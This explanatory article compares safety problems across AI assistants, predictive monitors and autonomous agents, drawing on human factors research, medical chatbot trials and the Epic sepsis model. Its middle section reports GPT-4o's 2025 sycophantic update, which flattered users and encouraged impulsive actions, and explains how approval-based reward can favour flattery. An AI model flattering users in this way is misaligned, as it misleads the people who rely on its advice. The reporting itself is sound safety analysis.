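# How the safety problem differs across AI assistants, predictive monitors and autonomous agents

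## Three ways of deploying an AI system, and the human's part in each

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can respond to a person's request, scan a stream of data and raise an alarm, or act without a person carrying out each step. Each of these deployment modes gives the people around the system a different job. Human factors psychologists and engineers were studying that job decades before chatbots, mostly in chemical plants, control rooms and cockpits. Their work bears on AI safety because the harm from a wrong output depends a good deal on whether somebody reads it before it is acted on and has the time and knowledge to catch the mistake.

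### Assistant, monitor, agent

An assistant responds when a person asks and leaves any action to that person. For example, a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes asks a chatbot how returns work, gets a list of steps, and decides whether to follow them. An error in the list has no effect until the customer acts on it.

A predictive monitor scans a stream of data without being asked and raises an alert when its estimate of risk passes a threshold. Banks, for example, use this kind of software to score each card payment for the likelihood of fraud. When a score passes the threshold the bank has chosen, the cardholder gets a text message or an employee gets a case to review. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also bothers more honest customers, such as those buying petrol abroad.

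An autonomous agent acts in the world without a person carrying out each step. In May 2024 Google previewed an agent that would return a customer's shoes by finding the receipt in their email, filling in the online form and scheduling a pickup. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) gives four marks of a more "agentic" system: it takes direct action like this, pursues complex goals, works in complex surroundings, and can make and revise a plan. An agent can also be a physical machine, such as a self-driving car.

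Agents of that generation were not good. When Toner and colleagues asked one to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Part of the trouble is that errors compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, finishes a twenty-step task correctly only about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Agents have improved a lot since. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. But longer tasks have more steps, so errors still compound.

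The three modes are ways of deploying a model, and the same model can serve in all of them. An employee who asks a language model connected to an office inbox to summarise a long thread is using an assistant. If the company runs the same model over every incoming message to flag probable scams, it has a predictive monitor. If it then lets the model reply to messages, delete them and pay invoices, it has an autonomous agent. The model doesn't need retraining, because the difference lies in the software around it, which developers call scaffolding or a harness. This software gives the model its instructions and turns some of its text into tool calls, which are structured commands that make other software do something.

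*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) defines a system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which actions have their consequences, and U is the user or institution that delegates the authority to act. Changing H, E or U produces a different system with different risks, even if M stays the same. A system with a more capable model is therefore not necessarily more dangerous, since a weak model may have the payroll password while a strong one has no means of acting. For this reason, Zhu and Cai object to ranking systems on a single scale of autonomy.

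Products often combine these modes. Many banks' fraud systems text the cardholder about some payments and block others automatically, so the same software is both a monitor and an agent. A modern car warns its driver about some hazards and brakes for others. It therefore makes more sense to classify each function by mode than to classify the whole product.

### Which part of the work the machine takes over

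*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation more finely, into four functions that a machine can take over from a person: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, one device might draw attention to a patient's abnormal readings, another combine the readings into a diagnosis, a third recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump deliver the drug. A hospital can automate any of these without the others. For example, a doctor might choose the treatment unaided after a machine has made the diagnosis.

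Each function can also be automated to different degrees. A machine that helps choose an action may offer several options, pick one and wait for approval, or pick one and go ahead unless somebody vetoes it. The three modes map onto the four functions roughly as follows.

| Function | Assistant | Predictive monitor | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | In part: the user supplies the question and whatever details seem relevant | Yes, continuously | Yes |
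| Analysing it | Yes | Yes, usually into a risk score | Yes |
| Choosing an action | Often recommends one; the user decides | Seldom goes beyond "look at this" | Yes, within limits that its operator sets |
| Carrying it out | No | No, apart from raising the alert | Yes |

An assistant can influence the choice of action more than a monitor does, since people ask chatbots what they should do and get an answer. But it depends on the user to ask and to mention the detail that matters. A monitor needs no prompting and seldom recommends anything, yet it influences which cases a busy person looks at. The agent's column differs most in its last row, and a long debate over whether developers should build "tools" and "oracles" instead of "agents" is largely about that difference.

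### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

An overseer is the person an organisation expects to notice a system's errors and to correct or stop them. Overseers can be in one of three positions. A human is in the loop if a person must approve or carry out each consequential step, and on the loop if the system acts while a person watches and may intervene. Humans are out of the loop if nobody is watching in time to change the outcome, even if someone reads the logs later.

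An assistant's user is always in the loop, because nothing happens until the user acts on its advice, but the user may not know enough to judge that advice. An agent can run under any of the three arrangements, and often runs under several at once. For example, it may read files freely, send messages while its owner watches, and stop for approval before it spends money.

The monitor is unusual because a person is in the loop only when it raises an alert and someone has to decide what to do. If a fraudulent payment scores just under the alert threshold, the bank's staff have no decision to make about it unless they have some other reason to look.

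Human factors researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator who is at the controls but has lost track of what the machine is doing. A person whose formal role is on the loop can therefore be out of it psychologically. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and research on human attention supports their warning.

### Why watching a machine is hard

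Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An overseer's job changes from doing a task to checking that a system is doing it, and people have several well-documented weaknesses at checking.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, over other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, such as accepting a spell-checker's wrong correction, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a misspelling because the spell-checker did not underline it. In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would never do so because of such an alert alone.

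Complacency is a related problem. People check a machine less the longer it has worked well, so the person overseeing a reliable system tends to be inattentive when it fails. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that pointed out aircraft on conflicting courses. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually. As people pay less attention, they also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. The usual remedies are of limited help. Experts show these effects as well as novices, a second crew member does not reliably prevent them, and studies differ on which errors special training reduces.

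The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers there regarded human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. The designers automated what they could and left operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly watching the automated systems and taking over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement demands the most from people in the areas where automation has made them weakest.

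An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skill, and skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone who must step in at once has to act with hardly any of that knowledge. And because people take over when the process is already going wrong, they need more than ordinary skill.

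Bainbridge argued that people are also poorly suited to monitoring. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. The predictive monitor is therefore itself a remedy for the limits of human attention. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm has stopped working, which takes the same sustained attention. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

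If engineers install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether they look acceptable overall, and if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, he has no sound basis for that either. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She was thinking of computers whose rules an engineer could, given time, read line by line. The overseer of a language model is in a worse position because there are no such rules to consult.

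Her argument rested mostly on observation and scattered experiments. Researchers have since pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with people's performance, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings). People tended to perform better with more automation while it worked (an average tau of +0.51 over 16 experiments). When it broke down completely and they had to do the job by hand, they tended to perform worse if the task had been more automated beforehand (−0.34 over nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29).

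The trade-off was steepest in six experiments that crossed the line between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. Their averages were +0.68 while things went well and −0.90 after a breakdown. This line matters for AI because most monitors only analyse information, while every agent selects actions. The −0.90 is weak evidence, however, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured a return to manual control, judging by the results listed for each. The ranks also show only the direction and consistency of an effect, not how many more errors people made, and most of the participants were students.

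These experiments also tested a visible failure, in which the automation stopped and everybody knew it. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously, but language models frequently don't. They can give a wrong answer in the same confident prose as a right one, so the overseer has no sign that it is time to step in. The laboratory result may therefore understate the problem for language models.

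Some specialists doubt how well such findings apply to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agree with him that models that sort automation by type and level may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want the field to study real operating environments instead of artificial ones. Research on partly automated driving, where the car steers and the driver supervises, also gives reason for doubt. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting an unhealthy level of mental workload and others a level similar to manual driving. The general direction of the effect seems mechanically plausible and fairly well supported, but an operator has to measure its size in a given job.

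### Six questions to ask of any deployment

An overseer's options vary from case to case, even within one mode. We can identify the differences by asking the same six questions about a hospital alarm, an autopilot or a software agent.

1. Who carries out the action? This settles the deployment mode. If a person does, a wrong output must pass through that person's hands before it can hurt anyone.

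2. What does a person see before the action takes effect? It might be a complete draft, a bare risk score, a one-line request for permission, or nothing. An overseer who sees only "Allow this command?" cannot judge much more than whether the system has been reliable so far, and that is an invitation to automation bias.

3. How long do they have to intervene? Bainbridge held that people can shut a process down by hand if it will keep for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. For failures that unfold within seconds she saw no substitute for a reliable automatic response. Where engineers could not provide one and the cost of failure was unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

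4. Can anyone undo it? An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file in seconds, if a copy exists. Nobody can recall a drug from a patient's bloodstream. Zhu and Cai point out that many tests of agents take place in settings that the tester can simply reset, so a good score there reveals little about recovery in a live bank or hospital.

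5. Who bears the harm? The user of an assistant often suffers from its bad advice personally and has a motive to check it. With monitors and agents the harm more often lands on someone else, such as a patient, a pedestrian or a company's customers. Zhu and Cai keep these people separate from the user U in their formula, because they may never have agreed to the delegation, and argue that they need their own means of learning what happened, contesting it and obtaining a remedy.

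6. Do many copies fail in the same way at once? Two human reviewers who each miss one error in ten will, if their mistakes are independent, both miss only one in a hundred. Two copies of one model given the same input may well miss the same one in ten, so the second copy adds next to nothing. The number of users matters as well. Bengio and colleagues put the people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. In a system with a tenth of those users, a fault that touches one in 100,000 reaches 700 people in a week, and each of them is likely to take it for an isolated mistake.

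## A trial of chatbots for medical advice, and a ChatGPT update that flattered users

An assistant's answers take effect only through its user, so the safety of a medical chatbot depends on both how good its answers are and what people do after talking to it. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured both in a randomised trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

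### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, gave them descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine the problems were their own. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best response, using a five-step scale that runs from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each case. Participants chose a step on the scale and named the conditions that led them to choose it. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the four doctors' list.

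The trial randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model as often as they liked. One used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and the third used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

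The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions without a participant in between. The models were very good at naming conditions this way, but the results were much worse when people used them.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
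| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. Chatbot users chose the right step in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

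The fall from an average of 94.9% to under 34.5% overstates the practical loss, because the scoring favoured long lists of conditions and participants named only 1.33 on average. The models were also much worse at choosing the right step than at naming conditions, and the right step matters more to a patient. They chose correctly 56.3% of the time on their own, against 43.0% for participants overall. Even so, chatbot users did no better than people with a search engine.

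The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked about these details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

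The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. Another model recommended both a partial US telephone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. The most alarming example involved the student with the headache, who has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Two participants described the headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

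The two messages differed in one respect, although Bean and colleagues present them as similar and the answers as inconsistent. Only the participant who got the correct advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a leading sign of this kind of bleed, so the omission was serious. But GPT-4o could have asked about it, and a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention in any case.

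Participants often left the right condition out of their final answers even when it had come up in conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. When the researchers asked for reasons, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. One held back a symptom to test the model's diagnosis against it later, and another noticed that Llama 3 had misread the problem and steered it to the right answer.

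Medical training doesn't necessarily solve this. Bean and colleagues cite one experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one. In both experiments, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

### Why tests without people missed it

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. An exam question contains all the necessary facts and usually offers a short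 list of answers, so it doesn't test the two stages where the trial's participants had trouble.

The researchers also tried a more realistic test, in which GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also behaved too uniformly, choosing the right step in either all ten attempts or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to how hard real participants found each scenario, and their success at choosing the right step was only weakly related to it.

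This is probably because a simulated patient passes on the case description fairly completely, in wording that another language model handles well. The human participants had the same description and still left things out. Someone who is really ill has no written description and may be frightened or in pain, but also has a stronger reason to persist than a volunteer earning £2.25. We can't tell from the trial which of these differences matters more.

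In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's senior researchers, argued that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials before patients take them. This standard is hard to meet because developers replace models far more often than drug companies replace drugs. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three developers had newer models by the time the paper appeared.

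They expected such models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. A model that asks better questions should recover some of the missing details, but it may not help a user choose between three plausible diagnoses.

Data exist on how the public uses newer systems, but they do not show whether those systems help people make better medical decisions. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 encounters in 2025 with Symptomate, a free online symptom checker. Visitors could choose between a structured questionnaire and a conversation with a language model, and the logs record the recommended level of care and what users said they would do next. Because visitors chose the version themselves, any difference in results may come from differences between the people who chose each one. Users' stated intentions also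 cannot show whether the recommendation was right. Researchers would have to repeat the randomised trial with newer models to find out whether they improve people's decisions.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it sorted patients by how urgently they needed care, which is called triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that in 51.6% of emergencies, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department.

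The team wrote 60 cases and submitted each in 16 versions, producing 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health did best with problems of moderate urgency. It recommended a doctor's appointment in 64.8% of cases that the patient could have monitored at home.

The 51.6% figure comes from 33 wrong responses out of 64, and all 64 concerned two patients. One was having an asthma attack and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the team added strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. A reviewer pointed out before publication that the set of emergencies was narrow, according to Ramaswamy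 and colleagues' published peer review file. The same reviewer observed that 960 responses are a weaker test than they sound if changing the patient's race or sex hardly alters the output.

We therefore can't conclude that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, but the team did find a specific, repeatable error. In the asthma case, the model identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide as a warning sign, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The error seems to occur with patients who are deteriorating but don't yet look severely ill.

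Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test was more like an exam than a conversation. The prompt, which Ramaswamy and colleagues reproduce in full in their supplement, required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

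Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave their own version of the asthma case to five newer models, 25 times requiring one of the four letters as the answer and 25 times allowing free text. When limited to the letters, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. The other two models, both Claude, recommended it every time in both formats. Across 17 scenarios, messages written in the style of a real patient raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%.

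This is good evidence that a test's format can create errors, but weaker evidence about the errors of ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test because OpenAI didn't offer it in Australia. Language models wrote the study's scenarios and judged the free-text answers. The pattern also changed when the researchers used the exact prompts from the Mount Sinai study. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 attempts despite having to pick a letter, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16. Removing the exam instructions from those prompts improved some models' results and worsened others'.

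ChatGPT Health's explanations also suggest that the errors weren't limited to its letter answers. In several of the asthma responses that Ramaswamy and colleagues reproduce, it wrote that the attack did not appear immediately life-threatening. A patient who read only the explanation would have had little reason to go to hospital that night. The exam-style instructions may have influenced the explanations too, but nobody has shown that they did.

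Another large test makes it less likely that requiring multiple-choice answers generally pushes models towards reassurance. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) also made models choose one of four levels of urgency, but for psychiatric cases. The chatbots rated only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, and 97.1% of all their errors overstated the urgency. However, each message contained every relevant fact and the median length was 564 words, and few people in a crisis would write anything so complete.

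OpenAI's objection was similar to that of Fraile Navarro and colleagues. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had built the product for conversations in which it can ask follow-up questions. That is a fair criticism of the Mount Sinai test, but Bean and colleagues allowed follow-up questions, and their participants still didn't benefit from much of the models' medical knowledge. How ChatGPT Health performs with real patients remains an open question, and OpenAI is best placed to answer it.

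One of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings doesn't depend on the choice of letters. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line's number when a user mentions suicide. For a patient who had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the message that described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also included normal test results, although the patient was in the same danger. The team's claim that the banner appeared more reliably in less dangerous cases is shaky because it rests on seven scenarios. The inconsistency is much clearer, and a user who gets no banner can't know that a slightly different message would have produced one.

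### How approval got into the training of GPT-4o

Users don't reliably notice when an assistant has failed to help them. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they made no better decisions. This is a problem for any developer that treats user satisfaction as a measure of quality. OpenAI ran into it in April 2025, when a ChatGPT update flattered users.

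On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model was very sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. People posted screenshots in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user on stopping their medication. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

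The fault arose in the last stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers. After that they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, other software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. OpenAI weighted and combined several scores, called reward signals. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

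A simplified example with invented numbers shows how adding user approval to the training reward can favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only quality counts, the honest answer scores higher. If approval makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, so training favours flattery even though quality has more than twice the weight of approval. OpenAI didn't publish its own numbers, but it similarly believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

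Sharma, Tong and colleagues had warned of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They examined people's comparisons of pairs of answers, the kind of data usually used to create reward signals. They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched their own views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support their concern. The company released the update because of the favourable results, and later called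 this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a particularly poor safeguard against flattery, because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the model to win. A model that had learned to flatter would likely do well on it. The testers had no better data than the company's analysts, but they judged the model by a different standard.

### Sycophancy and dependence since then

OpenAI said afterwards that behaviour problems could block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to check for sycophancy before releases and to give more weight to testers' impressions. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the results suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy once they measure it.

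OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu at the same launch, and so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some preferred its style or had built their work around it. Others said it was like losing a friend, which suggests that a model's warmth can be a reason to keep using it, whatever the quality of its advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.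 They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. In such conflicts, part of the harm falls on the other person, who isn't in the conversation and can't correct the user's account.

The evidence on emotional dependence is harder to interpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a text or voice version and to different kinds of conversation. Whatever the version, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more.

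In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. Single-message tests, including those of ChatGPT Health and the 15 psychiatric chatbots, can't detect this decline, which may well pose the greatest risk to the people who talk to the model most.

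### What one user can check

Users of an assistant have some advantages over other overseers. They see the whole answer before anything happens and can usually think about it for as long as they like. They can also ask a further question or consult another source, as some participants in Bean and colleagues' trial did, and they have good reason to when their own health is at stake.

People tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know, which makes its answers hard for them to check. Bainbridge's objection to having operators check a computer that decides better than they do also applies to a patient using a chatbot. The assistant's confidence isn't a reliable guide either. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked their chatbots to rate how sure they were, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 of the emergencies they under-triaged. False reassurance may also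 be impossible to undo, because someone having an asthma attack who accepts the advice to wait a day may die before they can ask again.

Users also cannot easily recognise a mistake as part of a pattern. The participant who was told to lie down in a dark room did not know that someone else with nearly the same symptoms had been told to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues noticed the contradiction because they had both transcripts. Similarly, a user who receives a single compliment from a chatbot may reasonably think they earned it, but GPT-4o's sycophancy became obvious to the public when people compared screenshots.

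Only the provider can routinely make such comparisons across all its users. Medical Economics reports that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about their health in January 2026. Even a rare fault would reach thousands of them, but they would be so scattered that no doctor or hospital would be likely to see enough cases to suspect a common cause. Outside researchers can find some faults by submitting test cases, as the Mount Sinai team did, but they can't see how often similar cases occur among real users or what patients do next.

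But a provider can have the data and still misread it. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI took the reactions of a large number of users as a sign of success. To catch an error that users like, a provider has to check a sample of answers against something other than user approval, such as a doctor's judgement or what later happened to the patient.

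## Sepsis alerts in hospitals, and a language model that checks clinicians' notes

A chatbot can help only if a patient thinks to ask it, whereas a predictive monitor checks every patient whether or not anyone is worried. Hospitals have used these monitors for years to look for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) puts US adult hospital stays for sepsis at 1.7 million a year, and cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. The early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many less dangerous illnesses. A monitor that correctly identified patients with sepsis a few hours early could save many lives if someone acted on its alerts.

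### From a patient's record to an alert

The best-known sepsis monitor in the United States is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which sells hospitals software for patient records, released the first version in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the latest entries in each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, the system alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics.

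The first version used logistic regression. It multiplied each entry in the record by a fixed weight and added up the results:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x is an entry such as the patient's temperature, and each b is a weight that Epic estimated from 405,000 past patient encounters. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turned the total, z, into a probability. The second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier trees. Hospitals train it on their own past patients. Its inputs are the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures.

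Both versions depend only on what staff have entered, and some entries reflect what the staff already suspect. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun to treat an infection, and the resulting alert would come too late to help.

### What the first outside test found

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version before independent researchers published a large test of it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, went back through 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores with the patients' later outcomes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 6.6%.

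The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. If we picked one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly gave no alert for 83% of those who didn't (its specificity). The practical effect of that specificity depends on how many patients have sepsis.

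Consider 1,000 hospital stays with the same rates:

- About 66 patients develop sepsis. The model flags 22 of them and misses 44.
- The other 934 don't develop sepsis. The model wrongly flags 17% of them, which is 159 patients.
- Staff therefore receive alerts about 181 patients, of whom 22 have sepsis. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be correct, is 22/181, or 12%.

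If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of patients with the condition, the positive predictive value is sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)). When p is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, because even a low false alarm rate applies to a very large group of patients without the condition. This base-rate problem affects any monitor that looks for something rare.

Even the correct alerts were less useful than they appeared. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom clinicians had failed to give timely antibiotics. For most of the other sepsis patients it flagged, clinicians had acted in time anyway.

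Epic replied that hospitals could choose a different threshold. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. The Michigan team objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, not its calculations. One member explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Billing codes show that a patient had sepsis at some point, but a warning is useful only if it comes before doctors have noticed the condition.

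Some hospitals also got different results from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in different validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Those hospitals arguably needed a good monitor most. A hospital that relied on another's results could easily have overestimated or underestimated how well the model would work for its own patients.

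### Moving the threshold, and alarm fatigue

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, as Epic said, but it would also increase missed cases. The table shows this for the same 1,000 stays. The middle row uses the Michigan figures, and the other two use invented figures roughly consistent with the model's AUC.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Positive predictive value |
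|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (invented) | 15% | 95% | 10 | 47 | 56 | 18% |
| 6 (Michigan) | 33% | 83% | 22 | 159 | 44 | 12% |
| Lower (invented) | 60% | 60% | 40 | 374 | 26 | 10% |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one catches 18 more patients with sepsis but adds 215 false alarms, or about 12 for each extra patient. That may seem worthwhile, since a false alarm takes up several minutes of a nurse's time while a missed case can be fatal. Radpour (2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, describing a false positive as friction and a missed hazard as a catastrophe.

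False alarms can cause misses, because people who receive many of them tend to respond more slowly, or not at all, to the true ones. This tendency is called alarm fatigue. A nurse who has checked seven flagged patients and found nothing has good reason to expect that the eighth alert is also false.

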